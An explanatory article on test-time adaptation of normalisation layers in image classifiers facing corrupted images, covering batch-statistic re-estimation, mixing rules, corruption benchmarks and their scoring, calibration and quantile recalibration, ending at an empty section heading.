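# Test-time adaptation of normalisation layers to corrupted images: batch statistics, affine parameters and entropy objectives

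## Normalisation layers, image corruptions and how robustness is scored

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained neural network after deployment, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives for prediction. In image classification, it is mainly used to handle corrupted images. A classifier trained on clean, labelled photographs loses much of its accuracy when later photographs are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. Adaptation recovers part of that accuracy without the original training set. The source model is the network at the end of training, and the target data are the unlabelled, shifted images it has to classify after deployment.

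Most of the methods act on the normalisation layers, a small part of the network, and most of the published results come from three benchmarks of artificially corrupted images. Scores on these benchmarks need some care to interpret, because the same network can look mediocre or very poor depending on which average a paper reports.

### Covariate shift

Consider a factory camera that checks bottles for cracks while dirt slowly builds up on its lens. Every picture becomes duller and more speckled. A cracked bottle is still a cracked bottle, though, and a human inspector would go on applying the same rule. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs change and the labelling rule does not. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, give dirt on a camera as one of their motivating cases. In their definition,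 for images $x$ and labels $y$,

$$p_{\text{source}}(x) \neq p_{\text{target}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x).$$

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), distinguishes covariate shift from label shift, where the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. Its example is a medical classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used in a region where the disease is common. Under concept shift, the labelling rule changes. For example, road-surface features that meant "safe" in dry weather mean "unsafe" in the wet. The methods for corrupted images assume covariate shift, and label shift can badly degrade their performance.

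The definition does not quite fit real corruption. If enough dirt on the lens hides the crack, no method can recover the label from the pixels. Benchmarks still use the original picture's label, so some of the error on the most corrupted images may be unavoidable.

### What a batch normalisation layer computes

A convolutional network slides many small filters over an image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each location. The next layer takes these channels as input. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a layer that speeds up training by standardising each channel over the current batch, the group of images the network processes together.

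Take a batch of $m$ images and a channel $k$ whose grid has $p$ rows and $q$ columns. The layer pools all $m' = m\,p\,q$ values of that channel, across images and locations, and computes

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{n,i,j} x_{n,k,i,j}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{n,i,j}\left(x_{n,k,i,j}-\mu_k\right)^2,$$

$$\hat{x}_{n,k,i,j} = \frac{x_{n,k,i,j}-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}}, \qquad y_{n,k,i,j} = \gamma_k\,\hat{x}_{n,k,i,j}+\beta_k.$$

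Here $n$ indexes the image and $(i,j)$ the location, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. With 64 images and a 7-by-7 grid, each mean and variance is computed from 3,136 values, though values from the same image are far from independent.

The equations use four quantities per channel. The mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ are the batch statistics, which the network calculates from whatever data pass through it. Gradient descent learns the other two, the scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$, together with the filter weights by reducing the error on labelled training images. Ioffe and Szegedy included these affine parameters because standardisation alone would limit what a layer can represent. If $\gamma_k$ equals the channel's standard deviation and $\beta_k$ equals its mean, the layer undoes the standardisation.

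Papers sometimes call all four "BN parameters", which obscures the distinction that matters most for adaptation. Running new images through the network is enough to re-estimate the mean and variance. Changing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ requires a loss function and a gradient, and target data have no labels for computing the usual loss.

A standard network holds all four constant at test time. It keeps $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as training left them, and in place of the batch's own mean and variance it uses stored averages from the training batches. Ioffe and Szegedy considered dependence on the batch "neither necessary nor desirable during inference", since the output should depend on the input alone. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the same reason: a prediction for one image should not vary with the other images that happen to share its batch. With four constants the layer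 reduces to a fixed linear function,

$$y = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{source},k}^2+\varepsilon}}\;x + \left(\beta_k - \frac{\gamma_k\,\mu_{\text{source},k}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{source},k}^2+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

This works well on clean images, but on corrupted images the stored statistics no longer match the data. If the target images give a channel the mean $\mu_{\text{target}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{target}}$, then its values after the stored standardisation have mean $(\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{source}})/\sigma_{\text{source}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{target}}/\sigma_{\text{source}}$, ignoring $\varepsilon$. Suppose training stored a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and noise moves the channel to a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The standardised values now have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while $\gamma$,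 $\beta$ and every later layer were trained with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One possible remedy is to recompute the means and variances. Ioffe and Szegedy already planned, in their conclusion, to test whether this alone would let a network generalise to new data.

Ioffe and Szegedy hypothesised that batch normalisation works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the drift in each layer's inputs as earlier layers change during training. This is different from the shift between clean and corrupted images, and adaptation methods do not depend on this hypothesis.

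### Group and layer normalisation

Layer and group normalisation use the same formula as batch normalisation and also have a per-channel $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Wu and He (2018) show in *Group Normalization* that the methods differ only in which values go into the mean and variance. Layer normalisation, from Ba and colleagues' *Layer Normalization* (2016), computes these statistics over all channels and locations of a single image. Group normalisation divides the image's channels into 32 groups by default and computes the statistics within each group.

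Layer normalisation and group normalisation therefore work on one image at a time. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes this as a key advantage of layer normalisation, which needs no batch at inference, and the same holds for group normalisation. Networks normalised in these ways store no training statistics that could go out of date, so there are none to re-estimate. A method that adapts only the normalisation layers can therefore change only $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

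Wu and He also compared normalisation layers on clean images. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the field's usual reference model, with 32 images per processor. Its error on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 23.6% with batch normalisation, 24.1% with group normalisation and 25.3% with layer normalisation. When they trained with only 2 images per processor, the error rose to 34.7% with batch normalisation but stayed at 24.1% with group normalisation. Batch normalisation did worse because it estimated the mean and variance from too few images, and the same problem arises when an adaptation method uses small test batches.

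### Which data each setting needs

Several lines of research try to adapt a model trained on one kind of data to another, and their names overlap. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four settings by the data each requires.

| Setting | Labelled source data | Target images | Target labels | When learning from target data happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | no | yes | yes | before deployment |
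| Domain adaptation | yes | yes | no | before deployment |
| Test-time training | yes, with an extra task | yes | no | during testing |
| Fully test-time adaptation | no | yes | no | during testing |

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and needs labelled target images. Domain adaptation doesn't need those labels, but it needs source and target data together during training. Test-time training adds a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, to the original training run, then continues training on that task with the test images. It therefore cannot start from a network trained without that task. Fully test-time adaptation needs only the source model and the target images.

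There are practical reasons for the restriction. Wang and colleagues note that an owner may release a model without its training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, describe a hospital vision system whose developers may not know which scanner will produce its images and may not have permission to pool images from many hospitals. Rusak and colleagues call their setting source-free domain adaptation and place it between domain adaptation and robustness research, which tries to harden a network before deployment and does not change it afterwards. These terms are used loosely, and Maharana and colleagues count test-time training as a form of test-time adaptation, so a method's requirements are a better guide than its label.

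### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and ran each one through 15 corruption programs at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). The result, ImageNet-C, has 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million pictures. The corruptions fall into four families:

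- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Many of these corruptions imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Where possible, the programs vary their output, so each foggy image has different fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. Apart from that, each image has only one corruption, whereas a real photo can have several at once, such as fog and dirt on the lens.

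CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme of 15 corruption types and five severities to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes. Both benchmarks take little compute to run but are still hard. Wang and colleagues report that at severity 5 their unadapted 26-layer network misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C images and 67.2% of CIFAR-100-C images.

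Hendrycks and Dietterich made four further corruptions, one for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. These held-out corruptions do not count towards the benchmark score, and researchers can use them for development.

### Mean corruption error

The official score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

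$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The formula divides the network's total error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and then averages the 15 ratios, so AlexNet itself scores 100%. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that any baseline would have worked.

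A worked example needs raw errors, and *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu et al., 2022) lists them for an unadapted ResNet-50 under every corruption and severity. The table gives the percentage errors for two of the 15 corruptions and the average over all 15.

| Severity | Gaussian noise | Brightness | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 53.8 | 27.6 | 50.2 |
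| 3 | 72.4 | 30.4 | 60.3 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 34.9 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 97.8 | 41.1 | 82.0 |
| Mean | 70.7 | 32.0 | 60.8 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80% on Gaussian noise and 57% on brightness. These scores are ResNet-50's average error divided by AlexNet's, which must be about 88% on Gaussian noise and 56% on brightness. Because of this division, cutting ResNet-50's average error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by about 1.1 points on Gaussian noise but about 1.8 on brightness, so gains on mild corruptions count for more.

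The same unadapted ResNet-50 has three different published scores, depending on the metric. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7%. Schneider and colleagues give the same mCE and also an accuracy of 39.2% over all corruptions and severities, or an error of 60.8%. Rusak and colleagues, comparing it with methods that report only the strongest corruptions, list an error of 82.0% at severity 5. If a new method brought ResNet-50 to "60%", that would be practically no improvement as a mean error, but a gain of almost 17 points as an mCE and 22 points as a severity-5 error.

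All three figures mix robustness with ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean ImageNet images wrong, while AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong. To account for this difference, Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by about 47 points and AlexNet's by about 45. Over all corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. By this measure, years of better architectures had made networks more accurate but had not reduced how much accuracy they lost under corruption.

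An average score can also hide cases where adaptation lowers accuracy. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) scored all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately. The unadapted network's accuracy fell from 86.9% at severity 1 to 56.5% at severity 5, and each of the three adaptation methods they tried raised the overall mean by more than 12 percentage points. But each method did worse than no adaptation on six or seven combinations. These were mostly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

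### Scoring a model that changes during the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their benchmark for networks that stay fixed, and told researchers not to train on its images. Adaptation methods learn from those images, but without their labels. Schneider and colleagues argued that judging each image in isolation is too strict for many uses, since a car in a sandstorm takes thousands of images of the same sandstorm. They proposed reporting scores for three cases: *ad hoc*, with one image at a time; partial adaptation, with batches of 8; and full adaptation, with all 50,000 images of one corruption and severity. An adapted network uses information that a fixed network doesn't have, so ranking the two on one leaderboard gives little evidence of which network is better in itself.

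The order of learning and predicting also affects the score. Online scoring uses the prediction the model makes for each batch as it arrives. In TENT, the entropy-based method of Wang and colleagues, the gradient from one batch changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ only from the next batch onward, so the first batch gains nothing from the learning. Under offline scoring, the model adapts on the whole target set and then predicts the same images again. TENT's error on ImageNet-C was 44.0% online and 42.3% offline. Offline scoring suits an archive of old photographs, but not a moving car, which has to classify images as they arrive.

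Another setting to check is how often the model is reset. Niu and colleagues normally return it to its source state after each combination of corruption and severity. Their "episodic" variant resets it after every batch, and their "lifelong" variant never resets it. Never resetting is the harder condition, and later benchmarks with continually changing corruptions are based on it. The number of images also varies. The continual tests that Maharana and colleagues survey usually use 5,000 ImageNet-C images per corruption, a tenth of the full set.

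Every adaptation method also has settings to tune, such as a learning rate or a confidence threshold, and a deployed model has no labels for choosing them. A researcher could use the benchmark's labels to pick whatever scores best on the 15 test corruptions, but a user could not do the same, and Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting the test corruptions leads researchers to overestimate robustness. These settings can greatly affect error. When Niu and colleagues raised TENT's learning rate tenfold under Gaussian noise, its error went from 45.3% to 45.1% at severity 3, but from 71.6% to 87.1% at severity 5.

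The held-out corruptions can be used to choose a method's settings without tuning on the test corruptions. Schneider and colleagues used them to select the one setting in their method, and Rusak and colleagues tuned everything on them, including the choice of loss function. Tuned this way, entropy minimisation, the objective behind TENT, reached an mCE of 51.6% on ResNet-50, against 53.5% for TENT itself. Rusak and colleagues credit careful model selection for the improvement. Tuning a new method but not the old one it is compared with can therefore be enough to produce a gap of a point or two. The held-out set is still an imperfect substitute for unknown corruptions, because its four corruptions come from the same four families as the test corruptions and are somewhat easier. The unadapted ResNet-50 has an mCE of 69.5% on them, against 76.7% on the test set.

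## Re-estimating batch statistics on the corrupted images

BN statistics adaptation, the simplest form of test-time adaptation, changes only the means and variances in the batch normalisation layers, so it needs no loss function or gradient. TENT and many later methods include it as a first step.

### AdaBN

Re-estimating batch statistics predates the corruption benchmarks. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) for networks trained on one collection of images and used on another. They hypothesised that the weights store the information needed to tell classes apart, while the BN statistics store information about the domain, meaning the kind of image the network receives. If so, new statistics are enough to adapt a network to a new domain.

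In a pilot experiment, Li and colleagues compared two image collections with the same classes, one from the Caltech-256 dataset and one from Bing image search. They passed batches of 64 images through a network trained on ImageNet, recorded the mean and variance of every channel in a layer, and trained a linear classifier to predict which collection each batch came from. The classifier was almost always right. The statistics differed between the collections in both shallow and deep layers, so they decided to adapt every layer.

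AdaBN computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over all the target images, uses them to standardise the channel, and then applies the old $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It requires no tuning. On Office-31, a benchmark of 31 kinds of object photographed in three settings, it raised average accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.7%. The gain was much larger for a model that outlines clouds in satellite images. When the model was trained on images from one satellite and tested on images from another, AdaBN raised its score on a measure of overlap with the true cloud regions from 39.0% to 64.5%.

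The pilot experiment supports half of the hypothesis by showing that the statistics carry information about the domain, but they could also carry information about the classes. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing this. In a ResNet-50 layer, two clean batches with different pictures had similar statistics, and so did two batches with Gaussian noise. A clean batch and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same pictures. Benz and colleagues concluded that the statistics describe an image's style and not its content. But batches from a test set of 1,000 classes usually mix many classes. If every picture in a batch shows a dog, the statistics will partly describe dogs, which is one reason later methods were designed for correlated or mixed streams.

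### Mixing stored and new statistics

In 2020 three groups tried the idea on corrupted images at about the same time. Schneider and colleagues added a safeguard for small batches. If the layer has only a few images to measure, its estimates are unreliable, so their rule mixes them with the stored training statistics:

$$\lambda=\frac{N}{N+n},\qquad \bar{\mu}=\lambda\,\mu_s+(1-\lambda)\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=\lambda\,\sigma_s^2+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_t^2.$$

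Here $s$ marks the stored source statistics, $t$ marks those of the test batch, $\lambda$ is the weight on the stored statistics, and $n$ is the number of images in the batch. $N$ is a pseudo sample size, meaning that the stored statistics count as much as $N$ extra images would. With $N=0$ the layer uses only the batch statistics, and as $N$ grows its statistics approach the stored ones used by the unadapted network.

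Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, and a corrupted batch of 8 images has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. With $N=16$, the stored statistics have a weight of $16/24=\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the batch statistics have a weight of $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The mixed mean is 0.33 and the mixed variance is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4=2$. The table shows what happens to an activation of 3, with the small constant $\varepsilon$ left out.

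| Statistics | Mean | Variance | Standardised value of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | 0.33 | 2 | 1.89 |
| Batch | 1 | 4 | 1 |

An activation of 3 is not unusual among the corrupted images, where it is one standard deviation above the mean. Normalising it with the stored statistics gives a value that was rare in the later layers' inputs during training. Normalising it with the batch statistics gives 1, and using the mixture moves the result a little over halfway from the stored-statistics value to 1.

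The rule differs slightly from pooling 16 clean images with 8 corrupted ones. With pooling, the difference between the two groups' means would add to the variance, raising it here from 2 to 2.22.

### How many images the estimate needs

Schneider and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet-C with the standard ResNet-50, whose mCE without adaptation is 76.7%. Using all 50,000 images for each corruption and severity lowered the mCE to 62.2%. With eight images it was 65.0%, and with a single image 71.4%. Their results for different batch sizes and values of $N$, given as mCE in per cent, show how much the small-batch scores depend on the stored statistics.

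| Images in batch | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=32$ | $N=64$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 61.6 |

With one image and $N=1$, the network does worse than AlexNet. With 128 images, the choice of $N$ changes the result by little more than a point. The stored statistics still help slightly there, since $N=128$ gives 61.6%, a little better than using all 50,000 images without stored statistics.

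Benz and colleagues drew one random batch of 32 images for each corruption and severity, replaced the stored statistics with that batch's instead of mixing the two, and classified the whole set. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, and its mCE fell from 76.7% to 64.9%. In a separate test with a small network and Gaussian noise, they saw no significant improvement from using more than 32 images.

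Choosing $N$ means balancing two errors. The stored mean is precise but belongs to the wrong images, while the batch mean belongs to the right images but is imprecise. Kimura (2025), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, derived the best weight for the mean of one channel. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the source and target means, with $\lambda$ again the weight on the stored mean. If the stored mean is exact and each test image supplies one independent value, the expected squared error is

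$$\lambda^2\Delta^2+(1-\lambda)^2\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the penalty for using the wrong mean, and the second is the batch's sampling error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma_t^2/n}{\Delta^2+\sigma_t^2/n}=\frac{N^*}{N^*+n},\qquad N^*=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The further a channel has moved relative to its spread, the smaller the $N$ it needs. In the worked example, $N^*$ is 4. Kimura's full formula also includes the sampling error of the training set, which is tiny, and a correction for skewed data. The skewness correction is hard to justify, because the expected squared error of a weighted average of two independent means depends only on their means and variances.

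Kimura ran no experiments, but Schneider and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula. It correctly predicts that the stored statistics should count for less as the batch grows. It also implies that the best $N$ is the same for every batch size, but in the table the best $N$ rises from 16 for one image to 32 for eight and 64 for thirty-two. The formula covers one channel's mean and ignores the variances and the way errors pass from layer to layer, so it can guide the trade-off but not replace tuning. For batches under 32 images, Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128.

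### Gains across networks

Networks other than ResNet-50 also improve. Schneider and colleagues adapted all 25 ImageNet networks in a popular software library, computing the statistics from 2,000 images at a time and using none of the stored ones. Every network improved, often by about 10 points of mCE.

Adaptation also improved networks that had been trained to be robust to corruption. AugMix trains a network on blends of randomly altered pictures, and DeepAugment trains it on pictures distorted by other neural networks. A ResNet-50 trained with both had an mCE of 53.6% before adaptation and 45.4% after. Robust training and adaptation therefore correct partly different errors, and a user who can choose how the network is trained has good reason to combine them.

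Schneider and colleagues also measured how far each corruption moves the statistics. They used the Wasserstein distance, which for one channel with bell-shaped values, scaled by the source variance, is

$$\widetilde{W}^2=\frac{(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2}{\sigma_s^2}.$$

In the worked example, the squared distance is $1+1=2$. The mixed statistics are closer to the batch's, at about 0.79. Averaged over the network's layers, the distance closely tracked the unadapted network's error, and the relation was nearly linear within each family of corruptions.

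This suggests a way to estimate a network's error without labels. For each family, Schneider and colleagues fitted a line to the held-out corruption and used it to predict the error on the others. For noise, they predicted an average error of 69.7%, but the actual average was 73.3%. For weather, they predicted 42.9%, but the actual average was 53.9%. The predictions underestimated the error in all four families.

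The distance between clean and corrupted statistics also correlated with the error that remained after adaptation. Corruptions that shift the statistics most tend to do other damage too. To measure that damage, Benz and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 directly on each CIFAR-10-C corruption, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. Under Gaussian noise at severity 3, the ordinary network classified 33.4% of images correctly. Re-estimating the statistics raised accuracy to 62.3%, and training on the noise reached 87.6%, so adaptation closed a little over half of the gap.

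### Calibration

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, studied how corrupted images can make a network both wrong and confident. Their method, prediction-time batch normalisation, standardises each test batch with its own statistics instead of the stored ones. Their ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.28% on ImageNet-C with batches of 100. They trained their own network and evaluated it on all 19 corruption types, so the difference from Schneider and colleagues' 62.2% is little evidence about which rule is better.

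A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{T}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|,$$

where $B_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$ and $T$ is their total number. Nado and colleagues also used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, which depends on both accuracy and confidence. Lower is better for both measures. For single networks on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, prediction-time statistics improved both.

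Their explanation is that corruption pushes activations outside the range of values each layer processed in training. Nothing in training constrained the network's output there, so it is often confidently wrong. Re-standardising brings the activations back into range. The adapted network was also less confident on corrupted images than on clean ones, which is appropriate because it still made more mistakes on them.

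Some of the improvement in ECE may come from lower confidence alone. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of uncorrupted photographs, prediction-time statistics improved ResNet-50's ECE from 0.085 to 0.065 but cut its accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% and made its Brier score about 6% worse. For ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks, prediction-time statistics improved accuracy and Brier score on ImageNet-C but worsened ECE. Nado and colleagues suspected that the way ECE groups predictions into bins caused this. Someone choosing a method by ECE alone could therefore pick a less accurate classifier.

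With prediction-time statistics, the prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch, a problem Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to avoid. Nado and colleagues tested a fix that kept the statistics from the first batch of 500 images of each corruption and severity and used them for all later batches. Performance dropped only marginally. The gain therefore comes from having statistics for the right kind of corruption, which need not come from the images being classified. A camera in steady fog could compute statistics from one batch, keep them fixed and then classify images one at a time.

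### Which layers and which statistics

Nado and colleagues tested the effect of using prediction-time statistics in only the last normalisation layer on CIFAR-10-C. When they did this in a ResNet-20 and kept the stored statistics in every other layer, the network did noticeably worse than with no adaptation. They also trained a different network whose only normalisation layer sat just before the final classifier. Using prediction-time statistics in that layer gave most of the calibration gain of the full method. A network can therefore be built to benefit from a single late correction, but in an ordinary network the last layer cannot undo errors that have built up in the layers before it.

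Benz and colleagues found similar results when they split networks into thirds and adapted one third at a time. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C had an accuracy of 74.0% without adaptation, 83.7% with new statistics in only the first third, 75.6% in only the middle third and 74.5% in only the last. Adapting every layer gave 83.1%, but most of the eight networks they tested did best with all layers adapted. The first third usually contributed most.

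They also replaced the mean and the variance separately, with results that differ sharply between benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and benchmark | Unadapted | Mean only | Variance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10-C | 68.2 | 69.3 | 79.3 | 73.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 39.2 | 37.2 | 34.2 | 48.7 |

On ImageNet-C, re-estimating only the means or only the variances is worse than re-estimating neither, but on CIFAR-10-C, the small network does best if it keeps its old means. Benz and colleagues did not explain the difference. Design choices that work on CIFAR may therefore not work on larger images.

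### Where new statistics do not help

BN statistics adaptation corrects a shift that the images in a batch share, because one mean and one variance cannot fit several different shifts. Schneider and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, so that a batch might contain fog, noise and blur at once. Adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues also combined as many as 19 corruption types and found that prediction-time statistics still gave better calibration than the stored ones, though the mixing reduced the benefit.

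Re-estimating the statistics can also reduce accuracy on mild corruptions. When Benz and colleagues adapted the ResNet-20 to brightness changes at severity 3, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 82.6%. A network trained on that corruption reached only 91.6%, so there was almost nothing to gain from adapting, and the less precise statistics did harm.

ImageNet-V2 is a similar case, because its pictures imitate the original test set, and Schneider and colleagues found no improvement on it at any batch size. Adaptation also fails on ImageNet-A, but for a different reason. That dataset consists of unaltered photographs selected because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong, and ResNet-50's error stayed above 99% after adaptation. Schneider and colleagues argue that the problem is the features the network learned to rely on. On corrupted images, the useful features are still present and only their scale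 and offset have changed.

The method can also work on shifts that aren't artificial. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9%.

The benefit also disappears for some networks trained on far more data. Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics lowered the mCE of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, from 66.6% to 56.7% when the network was trained on ImageNet alone. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same architecture barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a wider version got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also saw performance drop in a network trained with 300 million extra images. They suspect that such a large collection already contains images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics partly account for the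 corruptions.

Adaptation can still help a network that is already robust. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix started from an mCE of 44.5%, about the same as the widest Instagram network, and adaptation improved it to 38.0%. Some aspect of the large-scale pretraining seems to matter, but neither group isolated it. Anyone using a network pretrained this way should compare both sets of statistics on labelled corrupted images before switching.

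### Comparison with group normalisation

Group normalisation computes its statistics separately for each image, so it might cope with corruption without adaptation. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNets with group normalisation and compared their mCE with that of batch-normalised networks.

| Network | BN, unadapted | Group normalisation | BN, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
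| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 58.0 |

Group normalisation performed better than unadapted batch normalisation but much worse than the adapted version. Schneider and colleagues believe that corruption shifts the internal activations of both kinds of network. They suggest that the shift is harder to correct in a group-normalised network because the model's parameters absorb it, whereas in a batch-normalised network it appears in statistics that are easy to replace.

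Whether group normalisation or adapted batch normalisation performs better depends on the test. On the shuffled version of ImageNet-C, group normalisation had an error of 57.3%, compared with 60.9% for adapted batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10-C, Benz and colleagues found almost no difference for ResNet-50, with 82.4% accuracy for group normalisation and 83.1% for adapted batch normalisation. Adapted batch normalisation is the stronger choice for large images that share a corruption, but group normalisation is safer when the corruptions are mixed or there are too few images to estimate the statistics.

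### Matching the whole distribution

Two sets of values can have the same mean and variance but differently shaped distributions. One might have a single peak and the other two. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches the entire distribution of each channel.

Before deployment, they run 10,000 training images through the network and store 101 percentiles for every channel, from the minimum to the maximum, measured just after the normalisation layer. At test time they compute the same percentiles for the batch. A test value $x$ between the batch's percentiles $p^T_i$ and $p^T_{i+1}$ then moves to the matching position between the stored ones:

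$$x' = p^S_i+\frac{x-p^T_i}{p^T_{i+1}-p^T_i}\,\bigl(p^S_{i+1}-p^S_i\bigr).$$

A value 40% of the way from the batch's 70th percentile to its 71st moves to the point 40% of the way from the stored 70th percentile to the stored 71st. The minimum and maximum need a separate estimate because the largest value in 10,000 images is usually bigger than the largest in a batch of 128. Mehrbod and colleagues estimate the stored extremes by drawing 1,000 samples of 100 and averaging their minima and maxima.

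In a simple one-layer network, matching the percentiles of the corrupted activations to those of the clean ones provably recovers the clean activations exactly, provided the corruption changes each activation by some fixed increasing function. Matching only the mean and variance does so only if that function is a straight line. Random noise breaks the assumption because the same clean value can become many different noisy ones. The percentiles will still match, but individual values may be wrong.

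On ImageNet-C at severity 3, with batches of 128, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 41.6% without adaptation, 53.1% with batch statistics and 54.4% with quantile recalibration. Re-estimating the mean and variance therefore accounts for 11.5 of the 12.8 points gained. Quantile recalibration improved accuracy on noise by about three points over batch statistics, despite the theory's assumption, but reduced accuracy on defocus blur from 37.2% to 35.1%, compared with 38.0% for the unadapted network. Storing only 11 percentiles lowered accuracy by more than seven points, making this coarse version less accurate than plain batch statistics.

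Its main advantage is that it works with any normalisation layer. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation improved from 55.7% to 58.1%, and a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses layer normalisation, improved from 60.0% to 63.8%. These results fit Schneider and colleagues' view that networks without batch normalisation also have a shift that can be corrected. The drawback is that the setup step needs training images, so someone who has only downloaded the finished network cannot use the method. By contrast, the stored means and variances that the mixing rule uses come with every batch-normalised model.

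### Learned mixing weights for self-driving cars

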